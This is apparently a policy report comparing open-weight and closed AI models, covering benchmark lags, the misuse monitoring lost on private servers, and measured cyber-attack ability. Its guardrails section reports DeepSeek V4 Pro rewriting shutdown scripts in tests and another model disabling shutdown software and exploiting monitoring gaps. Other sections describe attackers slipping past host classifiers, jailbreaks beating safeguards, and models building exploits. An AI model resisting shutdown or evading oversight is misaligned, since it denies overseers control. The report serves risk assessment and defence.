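Private tests often involve different work from public ones, so secrecy can't fully explain the gap. PortBench requires a model to rebuild a whole program, while SWE-bench Verified mostly requires repairs to an existing one. Hosting may also exaggerate the gap. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the Chinese developers' own APIs and use other hosts, whose copies of a model sometimes perform slightly worse. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro itself, and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's reported score on one public test.

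AA-Briefcase tests models on long office projects built by industry experts. Moonshot AI's K3 scored 1543 on it in July, second only to Fable 5's 1574, even though the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) keeps the test set private.

Unreleased models are another source of disagreement. All of these estimates count from the day a closed model became public, but its developer may have had it for months. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the public could use Fable 5. Comparing models by when their training finished could therefore add almost four months to the lag, minus the time Moonshot takes to release a model after training it.

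### How CAISI's scale works

CAISI borrows its scale from school testing. It treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question, then estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together. If θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty, the model's chance of success is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves a task 80% of the time has odds of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4.

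For a model 200 points lower, the odds shrink by a factor of 10^(200/400), or about 3.16, from 4 to about 1.26. That is a probability of 1.26 ÷ 2.26, or about 56%.

This is almost exactly the gap between V4 Pro, at 800 points, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 999. GPT-5.5 scored 1260. By the same arithmetic, V4 Pro would solve only about 22% of tasks at the difficulty where GPT-5.5 solves 80%. CAISI plots the scores against release dates and fits one trend line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones. The American line runs about eight months ahead.

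Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes a popular Hacker News thread that called CAISI's V4 Pro evaluation a "hit piece" and objected to the choice of held-out benchmarks. CAISI says it committed to its tests before seeing any results. That would rule out picking the tests that made DeepSeek look worst, but the tests could still happen to favour American models, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench to check.

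CAISI's footnotes point to more specific weaknesses in its evaluation. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cybersecurity score from a subset of the tasks. It also scored ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, differently from the test's publisher. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning benchmark CAISI listed for V4 Pro, and that domain counts for a fifth of the overall result.

The gap between V4 Pro and the frontier also varied by task. V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, where GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but did far worse than GPT-5.5 on PortBench. The eight-month figure is a reasonable average of very different gaps, but it is little help in judging the gap on any particular job.

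### K3 and K3.1 Pro

K3 appeared to shorten the lag considerably. The newsletter Interconnects judged that it had fallen from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. K3's score on the version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in use that July suggests a similar lag. It scored 57, comparable to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released on 23 April. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights on 27 July, about three months later.

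Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their set of agent tests. They still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic's coding tools were better and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute had measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in cyber skills for the models just before K3.

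K3.1 Pro came closer still. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index when Moonshot launched it in October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. No model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had done so well against the frontier before. Moonshot published the weights in early November.

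Moonshot's extra training mostly made Kimi K3.1 Pro better than K3 at carrying out tasks. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) compares the two models on Artificial Analysis' tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model works through tasks by typing commands into a computer, the score rose from 13% to 67%. On CritPt, a set of hard physics problems, it rose only from 23% to 25%.

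K3.1 Pro did less well on Agent Arena, a ranking based on real use, where it came first among open-weight models but 13th overall. 问舟 explains that Arena estimates how much better or worse each model does than average, using signals from users' own sessions, such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands, rather than votes between two answers. Over more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro did 5.1% better than average, compared with 0.9% for K3.

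Arena's users choose the tasks, so developers can't easily train for them. A rank of 13th may be better than it sounds, because it depends partly on how many models each closed lab has entered. K3.1 Pro was weaker at getting users to confirm that a task was finished, ranking fourth among open-weight models.

On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the Intelligence Index so that 60% of it came from tests with private questions or held-out answers. K3.1 Pro's score fell to 46, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57. The gap between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 grew from 3 points to 12 in four days, although the models had not changed.

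Tuning to public tests may not explain the whole drop, because the new version also measured different work. Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA, an office-work test on which K3.1 Pro had nearly equalled Opus 5.5. It added Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, with a weight of 15%. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3.1 Pro trails Opus 5.5 on that test by 25 percentage points. If the index is a simple weighted average, the science test alone would account for almost 4 of the 12 points. The old index probably overstated K3.1 Pro's ability, but the new one doesn't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the choice of tasks.

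### Mathematics, coding and long tasks

Open-weight models look closest to the frontier in mathematics, mainly because the usual tests have become too easy. On CAISI's three sets of school-competition problems, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99%, about the same as the American models. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without the prompt format that Z.ai recommends.

The models still differ on harder questions. Franzen reports that Opus 5.5 scored 32% on CritPt and K3.1 Pro 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions, they scored 61% and 52%. Moonshot reports the opposite order when the models can use tools, with 70.0% for K3.1 Pro and 67.7% for Opus 5.5. Good tool use may make up for some of what K3.1 Pro lacks in knowledge or reasoning.

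Coding results range from a small lead to a very large deficit. Moonshot supplied every row of the table below except sudo L7, and not all the models were tested under the same conditions. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports the sudo L7 scores, which come from 60 tasks that require an agent to choose a design, spot hidden risks and recognise when working code should not be shipped.

| Test | Kind of work | K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
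|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a command line | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 75.5 | 74.2 | 74.1 |
| SWE-Marathon | Extended coding jobs | 51.7 | 46.3 | 42.5 |
| Program Bench | Coding | 31.5 | 65.0 | 50.0 |
| sudo L7 | Engineering judgement | 16.7 | 45.6 | 31.1 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex agent tasks | 43.2 | 42.6 | 41.8 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |

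A company could reasonably treat K3.1 Pro as a frontier model for fixing bugs and running tests, but probably not for deciding how a large system should be built. On sudo L7, K3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Argon, a closed model that scored 16.1%. Open-weight models therefore trail Anthropic and OpenAI on that test, but not every developer of closed models.

K3.1 Pro does worst on long tasks in science, where the agent also needs specialist knowledge. Length alone doesn't explain where it falls behind, since it does better on other long tasks. It leads on SWE-Marathon, and it scored 73% on AutomationBench, which covers workflows in business software, against 70% for Opus 5.5. On AA-Briefcase it beat GPT-6 Astra by about 110 points and trailed Opus 5.5 by 125.

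A score on long tasks doesn't show how much time or money the model needed. K3 took almost an hour on average for each AA-Briefcase task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. For an operator with its own servers, this would mean machines tied up for longer.

### What changed in November

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, within a week of the K3.1 Pro weights. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the new model 65 on the rebuilt index, 19 points above K3.1 Pro's 46. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which puts it at about 62.

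A new closed model immediately widens the gap in points, but it doesn't immediately add months to an existing lag. If K3.1 Pro was already five months behind the frontier on a test, its lag kept growing by one day each day, just as it had before Fable 5.2 was released. On tests where K3.1 Pro had been level with the best closed models, a higher score from Fable 5.2 started a new lag from zero.

Price may matter more to many buyers than the record. Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes for each task in the index, which few everyday jobs can justify. But OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, 11 points higher than K3.1 Pro, and costs the same as K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's API, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The cost of a finished job also depends on how many tokens each model uses. For customers content with a hosted model, control over the model and its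 data is therefore a stronger reason than price to choose K3.1 Pro.

The leading closed models also have limits. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

Epoch's four-month estimate stops in May and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 dates from July, so neither covers K3.1 Pro. The 19-point difference in index scores doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months either. The lag behind Fable 5.2 is counted from 9 November. An open-weight model would match it around May 2027 if the lag is six months, or between July and September if it is the eight to ten months typical of private tests.

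## What misuse monitoring is lost on private servers?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor everyone who uses the model. A willing third-party cloud host can take over most of the monitoring. On private servers, only the operator can monitor use, and an attacker running a private copy has no reason to. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the loss as permanent, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

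### What a host does

Monitoring starts when a customer opens an account. The host takes at least an email address and a payment method, and may ask for proof of identity or refuse certain customers. Anthropic, for example, doesn't serve companies under Chinese control. Attackers can bypass these checks with stolen credentials. In its September threat report, Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software access a model. The traffic appeared to come from the keys' owners.

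The host's servers record requests and replies. Classifiers, usually smaller models trained to recognise dangerous content, check both and can block them or alert a human reviewer. The logs matter because a single message often looks harmless. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that had Claude do 80 to 90% of the tactical work by presenting each step as a routine technical request. The campaign had about 30 targets. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic investigated after noticing suspicious activity in mid-September.

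When investigators confirm misuse, the host bans the accounts and uses what it learned to improve its classifiers. Some hosts also offer tiered access, which reserves sensitive abilities or new models for vetted customers. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, as part of a wider effort to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can get the model without breaking in.

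Hosts also publish threat reports, which describe attackers' methods and list traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders can block. As a last resort, a host can withdraw a model from all users.

The table shows what happens to each safeguard when someone other than the developer runs the model.

| Safeguard | Third-party cloud host | Customer's own servers | Isolated machine |
|---|---|---|---|
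| Identity checks | Yes, under the host's own rules | Only the operator's checks on its own users | Only control over who can reach the machine |
| Logs | If the host keeps them | If the operator keeps them | If the operator keeps them, on that machine |
| Classifiers | If the host installs them | If the operator installs them | If the operator installs them and carries in the updates |
| Account bans | Yes, but the customer can go to another host | The operator can remove a user, but no one can ban the operator | Same as on the customer's own servers |
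| Tiered access | Weak, because a refused customer can download the weights | Only inside the organisation | Only inside the organisation |
| Threat reports | Possible, about the host's own customers | Only if the operator reports an incident | Only if the operator reports an incident |
| Withdrawal | The host can remove its own copy | Only the operator can delete the model | Only someone with physical access can delete it |

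The entries in the cloud column depend heavily on the host. NVIDIA (2026) offers DeepSeek V4 Pro under its own trial terms, and another company could offer the same model under looser ones. Isolation protects everyone else in one way, because a model with no connection can't break into anything over the internet. It can still answer questions about pathogens or write malware that someone copies to a drive and takes elsewhere.

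### An espionage campaign on Claude

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's label for a Russian-speaking espionage operation. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. Its operators used Claude from initial research to sorting stolen data, so Anthropic could follow nearly all of the operation before disrupting it.

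If they had run the same model on their own machines, their target lists would have stayed private. A Ukrainian ministry might have noticed someone scanning its mail servers, but it wouldn't have known who else they were targeting.

The operators also had AI agents check whether security products were detecting their malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until nothing flagged it. Anthropic could see this process. Outsiders would have seen only new versions that their existing detection rules missed, and would have had to guess how the group was producing them so quickly.

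Running a model on private servers hides much less of an attack once it reaches its victims. The operators broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to servers that offered them malware. Microsoft reported on this technique in July 2026, before Anthropic did. The group also took mail from at least eight organisations by abusing the normal Microsoft 365 sign-in process, which would have left login records wherever the model was running.

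Without an account to ban, defenders would have responded more slowly, because they would have had to find the group's servers or clean up one victim at a time. The victims might also never have linked the hotel break-ins to the theft of a North African government's identity database, but Anthropic could because the same operators had used Claude for both.

Even with Anthropic's monitoring, the group stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including more than 300,000 national identity records. A banned group can also switch to an open-weight model if one is good enough for the work.

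Early detection was more effective against an influence operation that Anthropic calls GTG-54002. A French advertising agency used Claude to write at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites, supported by more than 250 fake commenting accounts. Anthropic traced the whole network to one account, which it removed before the sites had built a real audience. Social media companies usually notice such a campaign only once its posts are circulating. If the agency had run a private model, investigators would have had to start from the posts or from the sites' shared hosting.

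### DeepSeek's model without its guardrails

Hosts' filters also restrain some of a model's own bad behaviour. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested the August version of V4 Pro with and without protective filters, or guardrails. The model rewrote scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

DeepSeek commissioned the tests, but Concordia designed and ran them, and DeepSeek could not change the findings. A more serious problem is that the model often seemed to recognise the shutdown benchmark as a test, and Concordia advises caution about those results. The 40% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often V4 Pro would resist a real shutdown. The fall to 12% is probably more informative, since the model could recognise the test in both conditions.

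Concordia also found that V4 Pro had limited ability to copy itself or to act covertly for long, and whoever controls the server can always cut the power. But an operator who downloads the model should keep the shutdown controls where the model has no permission to edit them. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports a similar result from October, in which a Chinese AI-safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring, although its safety controls were stronger than in earlier versions.

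The guardrails also greatly improved resistance to deliberate misuse. V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers kept adapting their jailbreaks. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain on biological risks. An operator who installs no filters does not get this improvement.

DeepSeek has since changed its release process. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a policy of 3 December under which the company will retest each model without its external guardrails before publishing the weights, because people will download it in that form.

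### Do attackers run these models themselves?

In several of the documented cases of attackers using open-weight models, the requests went through a host. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware called LAMEHUG in emails to government officials. According to The Hacker News (2025), it sent fixed text descriptions of tasks to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and ran the commands that came back. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, attributes its use to the Russian group APT28. The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's API, so the host could have spotted and blocked the requests. The attackers could have avoided that risk by running the model themselves, since a 32-billion-parameter model fits on a gaming graphics card.

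Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek as an autonomous attacker in May 2026. Given one initial task, the model found a published exploit, located 84 possible targets and abandoned them as unpromising. It then searched for a better vulnerability and tried it. None of the automated attacks succeeded, although the hacker stole data from three organisations by conventional means.

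This hacker also used a hosted service, DeepSeek's own API. Hosting lets a company monitor for misuse but doesn't ensure that it will. OpenAI, whose tools the hacker had also tried, told Unit 42 that its systems had refused requests that broke its policies and had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 describes no similar action by DeepSeek.

The strongest evidence of wider use comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports the firm's finding that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after adopting DeepSeek and other open-weight models. TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs from these operations. One group wrote exploit code with DeepSeek, and another collected 1,000 internet addresses and mapped a company's domains. The firm had seen no case involving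 Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run. That explanation suggests some groups run their own copies of models, but the two groups described could equally have used DeepSeek's API.

Clear cases of attackers running a model on their own hardware are therefore hard to find, and much of the concern is about what attackers could do. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon says that criminals who now buy jailbreak prompts and stolen API keys can instead download GLM-5.2 and generate phishing emails and fraud scripts locally. Lawfare describes a hacker who carried out much of an attack with vague prompts to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and argues that a locally hosted Qwen 3.6 could now automate the same work.

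### Why private use is undercounted

Developers find misuse mainly in their own logs, so Anthropic's threat reports cover misuse of Claude. A group that had used a private copy of GLM-5.2 from the start would probably never appear in such a report.

Investigators who start from the attack often can't identify the model used. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw that let them bypass two-factor authentication on a popular administration tool. Google was highly confident that they had used AI, because the code had textbook formatting, tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score. It did not believe the model was Gemini, but couldn't identify it. TeamT5 also couldn't identify the model in some of its cases.

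Many discoveries also depend on the attackers' mistakes. Unit 42 learned of the DeepSeek campaign because the hacker's AI agent started a file server in the wrong directory and exposed the target lists, API keys and session logs. Another security firm, CyCraft, found thousands of screenshots that a small maker of hacking tools had left on a public drive.

Most attackers probably still rely on hosted models, which are convenient and need no hardware, so the hidden cases may be fairly few. Transmit Security cites a CrowdStrike finding that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model, and a Google finding that some "private" criminal models were really commercial services with a new front end. Forum mentions are only a rough guide to use, and CrowdStrike's figures predate GLM-5.2 and K3. More attackers could move to private servers as hosts improve their monitoring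 and capable models shrink enough to run on cheap hardware.

### The privacy case

Monitoring that exposes spies also covers innocent customers. In a report on one Chinese hacking group, Anthropic identified two members as undergraduates in Hunan and said that one had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another. Few people would object to that investigation, but a host that can learn this much about a hacker could learn as much about a lawyer's clients or a journalist's sources.

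The host may also use the data for its own purposes. *Cyber menu 2025*, from Estonia's state cybersecurity agency (RIA), notes that DeepSeek's terms of use allow it to collect user data, train on it and share it with other service providers. A government office avoids this by running DeepSeek's model on its own servers, but the problem would return if DeepSeek could monitor that private copy.

Security teams also need confidentiality. Lawfare reports that after an attack on its systems, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The analysis took hours instead of days, and the company could guarantee that no sensitive data had to leave its control.

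Requiring private copies of a model to report back to the model's developer would remove the main reason many organisations use them. This would also do little to stop criminals, who could delete the reporting code or block the connection.

### What could replace vendor monitoring

An honest operator can do most of the monitoring a host would do. It can log every request, including K3's full reasoning, and add filters using open-weight classifiers, which Meta and OpenAI have both published. Such a system could catch an employee misusing the model, an intruder with a stolen internal key or an agent tampering with its own shutdown script. The operator may do this better than a vendor would, because it knows what its staff should be working on. But someone who downloads a model to attack people will leave the logs off.

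Governments could instead require cloud hosts to keep logs, run classifiers and answer abuse complaints, whichever developer's model they serve. This would cover much of the use of the largest models, because few people can afford the hardware to run them. Hosts following such rules could catch traffic like LAMEHUG's requests to Hugging Face. But customers can move to a host in a country without the rules.

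Checks by compute providers would cover people who rent bare machines and install the weights themselves. The provider can verify who is paying and see how many accelerators they use, but it normally can't see the prompts, so a bank and a criminal group running K3 on 16 B200s would look much alike. The identity record would be most useful after an attack, once investigators had traced the attack to a rented server. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. A customer who only ran a finished model would have had to pass the identity check but would not have triggered a report. No check of this kind applies to someone running a small model on a gaming card at home.

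Defenders can detect attacks at the victim's end wherever the model runs. CERT-UA could study LAMEHUG because it arrived by email. Google found the two-factor exploit before the criminals' planned mass attack and helped the software's maker deal with the flaw. The hacker Unit 42 studied failed with one automated attack because the targets required a login. The operations in Anthropic's September report relied on familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched devices, so ordinary security measures still help.

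Defenders have less time, however. One criminal group went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Software that looks for known malware also works poorly against a group like GTG-20006, whose agents rewrite any program a security product recognises. Defenders have to watch for suspicious behaviour instead, such as an account that suddenly exports a whole mailbox.

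Biological misuse is harder to catch this way, because there may be no victim's network to watch. If someone plans work on a pathogen with a private model, the first sign anyone else sees may be an order for DNA or laboratory equipment.

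## How much harm could the released models do?

Publishing a model's weights adds harm only if people can then do damage that they couldn't already do some other way. This added harm is the release's marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

The second term covers everything attackers already have, including ordinary hacking tools, hosted models and earlier open-weight models. The evidence is best for cyber attacks and much thinner for biological and chemical weapons. The strongest open-weight models released in 2026 can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network, and can turn known software flaws into working attacks, though they do both less well than the strongest closed models.

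### Choosing the baseline

Hackers could already download GLM-5.2 when Moonshot published K3, so K3's marginal risk came from whatever it could do that GLM-5.2 couldn't. The risk would be much larger if measured against a world with no capable open-weight models. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a regulator who only compares each model with the one before it may approve many small increases in risk that add up to a large one.

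Closed models belong in the baseline too, but only to the extent that attackers can use them. Government testers usually switch off a closed model's filters to measure its full ability, and most attackers can't do that. A closed model can therefore score far higher than an open-weight one and still be less useful to a criminal. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Claude's safeguards are still far from perfect, since GTG-20006 ran much of its espionage through Claude before Anthropic stopped it.

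### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber skills, based on two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, finding software flaws and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

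The second was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to do the rest alone. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier.

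From these results AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 well, but V4 Pro's lag on the simulated network must have been longer than seven months, since it did worse than a model that was already behind. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. A model that stalls halfway may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may struggle to sustain a long plan.

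CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately in the same month and also found it similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber skills. On a set of difficult security puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39%, Opus 4.8 solved 48% and GPT-5.5 solved 70%.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could buy 71 runs with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra runs would help little if the model kept stalling at the same step. The saving is clearer on short tasks that both models solved every time, where V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so it may have paid different prices, and a group using its own hardware would also have different costs.

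### Kimi K3

The British and American institutes tested K3 together before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from the same simulated network and from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how powerful an attack it can build from each one. The top result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine.

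| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The leaders' ExploitBench average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21% earlier the same month, so differences of a few points on this benchmark mean little, but the gap between K3 and the leaders is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

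K3 also finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models finished in six or seven. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, if someone directs it and gives it initial access. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10% and attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A low success rate is less of a problem for a criminal who will accept any company as a victim than for a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry.

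K3's exploit scores are surprisingly weak given its strong results in coding and office work. The Decoder suggests distillation could explain the difference. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's outputs, it would have collected few examples of advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block those requests. This explanation is plausible but untested. A lab can also develop advanced hacking skill in a model without copying anyone, as Z.ai showed a few weeks later.

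### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of extra safety work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. According to Z.ai's own results, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds known flaws, beating Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench.

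Outside tests confirm a large improvement over GLM-5.2 but differ on how close GLM-5.3 is to the frontier. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits (working attacks on a software flaw) was more than double GLM-5.2's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. It also reports that the security research firm Irregular found a much wider gap. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, a record for an open-weight model, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate and slightly different assessment.

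GPT-6 Astra is newer than Mythos Preview, which accounts for some of this disagreement. The type of task probably matters too, since Anthropic measured single attacks on single flaws and Irregular measured long operations across several machines. GLM-5.2 had shown the same pattern in AISI's tests, where it lagged by four months on short tasks and almost seven months on the simulated network.

Estimates of GLM-5.3's overall cyber lag also seem to conflict. AsiaOne reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, put it at around four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at six to seven, using a version of Epoch AI's index built from security benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind that estimate:

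| Model | Release | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | 171 |

The closed frontier passed 160 in April, and GLM-5.3 reached it in August, about four months later. Epoch's estimate is two months longer because it counts back from October, when GLM-5.3 was still the best open-weight model on the index, so the two estimates agree fairly well. Epoch warns that some of the scores are based on only a few tests. The gap on general ability may be smaller, since *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in early December.

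### Published fixes for Firefox

When developers fix a flaw in an open-source program, the fix is often public before users receive it, a delay security researchers call the patch gap. During that time, anyone who understands the fix can work out the flaw and attack people still running the old version. Few attackers used to have the expertise to do this.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this on its own. They gave it only what was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours. The model produced a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, in as little as 12 hours. Loading a web page in an affected version was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer. Firefox has about 200 million users.

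Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole project, including the offline test environment and many preliminary trials, cost more than $100,000, or roughly $17,000 or more per version. A criminal group starting from nothing would pay some of those set-up costs, but then only about $1,000 for each new release.

This is some of the strongest evidence that an open-weight model can do real harm, because the target was current software that millions of people use. The model also can't have memorised the Firefox fixes, because they came out after it did. Memorised answers are more of a worry on ExploitBench and CyberGym, which use known flaws. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory in tests that forbade it.

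Epoch spent a similar amount on Google Chrome, but every attempt failed. The team doesn't find this very reassuring, because better prompts or a stronger model, such as K3.1 Pro, might succeed. The latest Firefox attacks also depended on a second, previously unpublished flaw, which Epoch reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

Closed models had already done similar work. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working code-execution exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches, and 8 full attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Anthropic's public models could also build some with their safeguards off. So the added risk from GLM-5.3 here comes from who can use this ability. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but Epoch's researchers met no refusals or blocks from any provider of GLM-5.3, including Z.ai.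 They had described the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would.

### How well do the tests predict real attacks?

Some features of the tests make the models look more dangerous than they are. The simulated network has no human defenders or defensive software, and setting off alerts carries no penalty. Its designers also built in a complete attack path, which a real network may not have. In a real company, an attack that sets off alerts might end at the third step, when someone notices it and disconnects the machine.

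Other features of the tests make the models look less dangerous. AISI made little effort to draw out the open-weight models' full ability, and says its set-up probably underestimates them slightly. The token limits stop attempts that might have succeeded if they had continued. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals in place, although anyone with the weights can remove them. Nobody in these studies fine-tuned a model for hacking, which a well-funded group could do. K3's overall cyber rating is especially uncertain because difficulties with hosting the model limited what the institutes could run, so the rating is based on ExploitBench alone.

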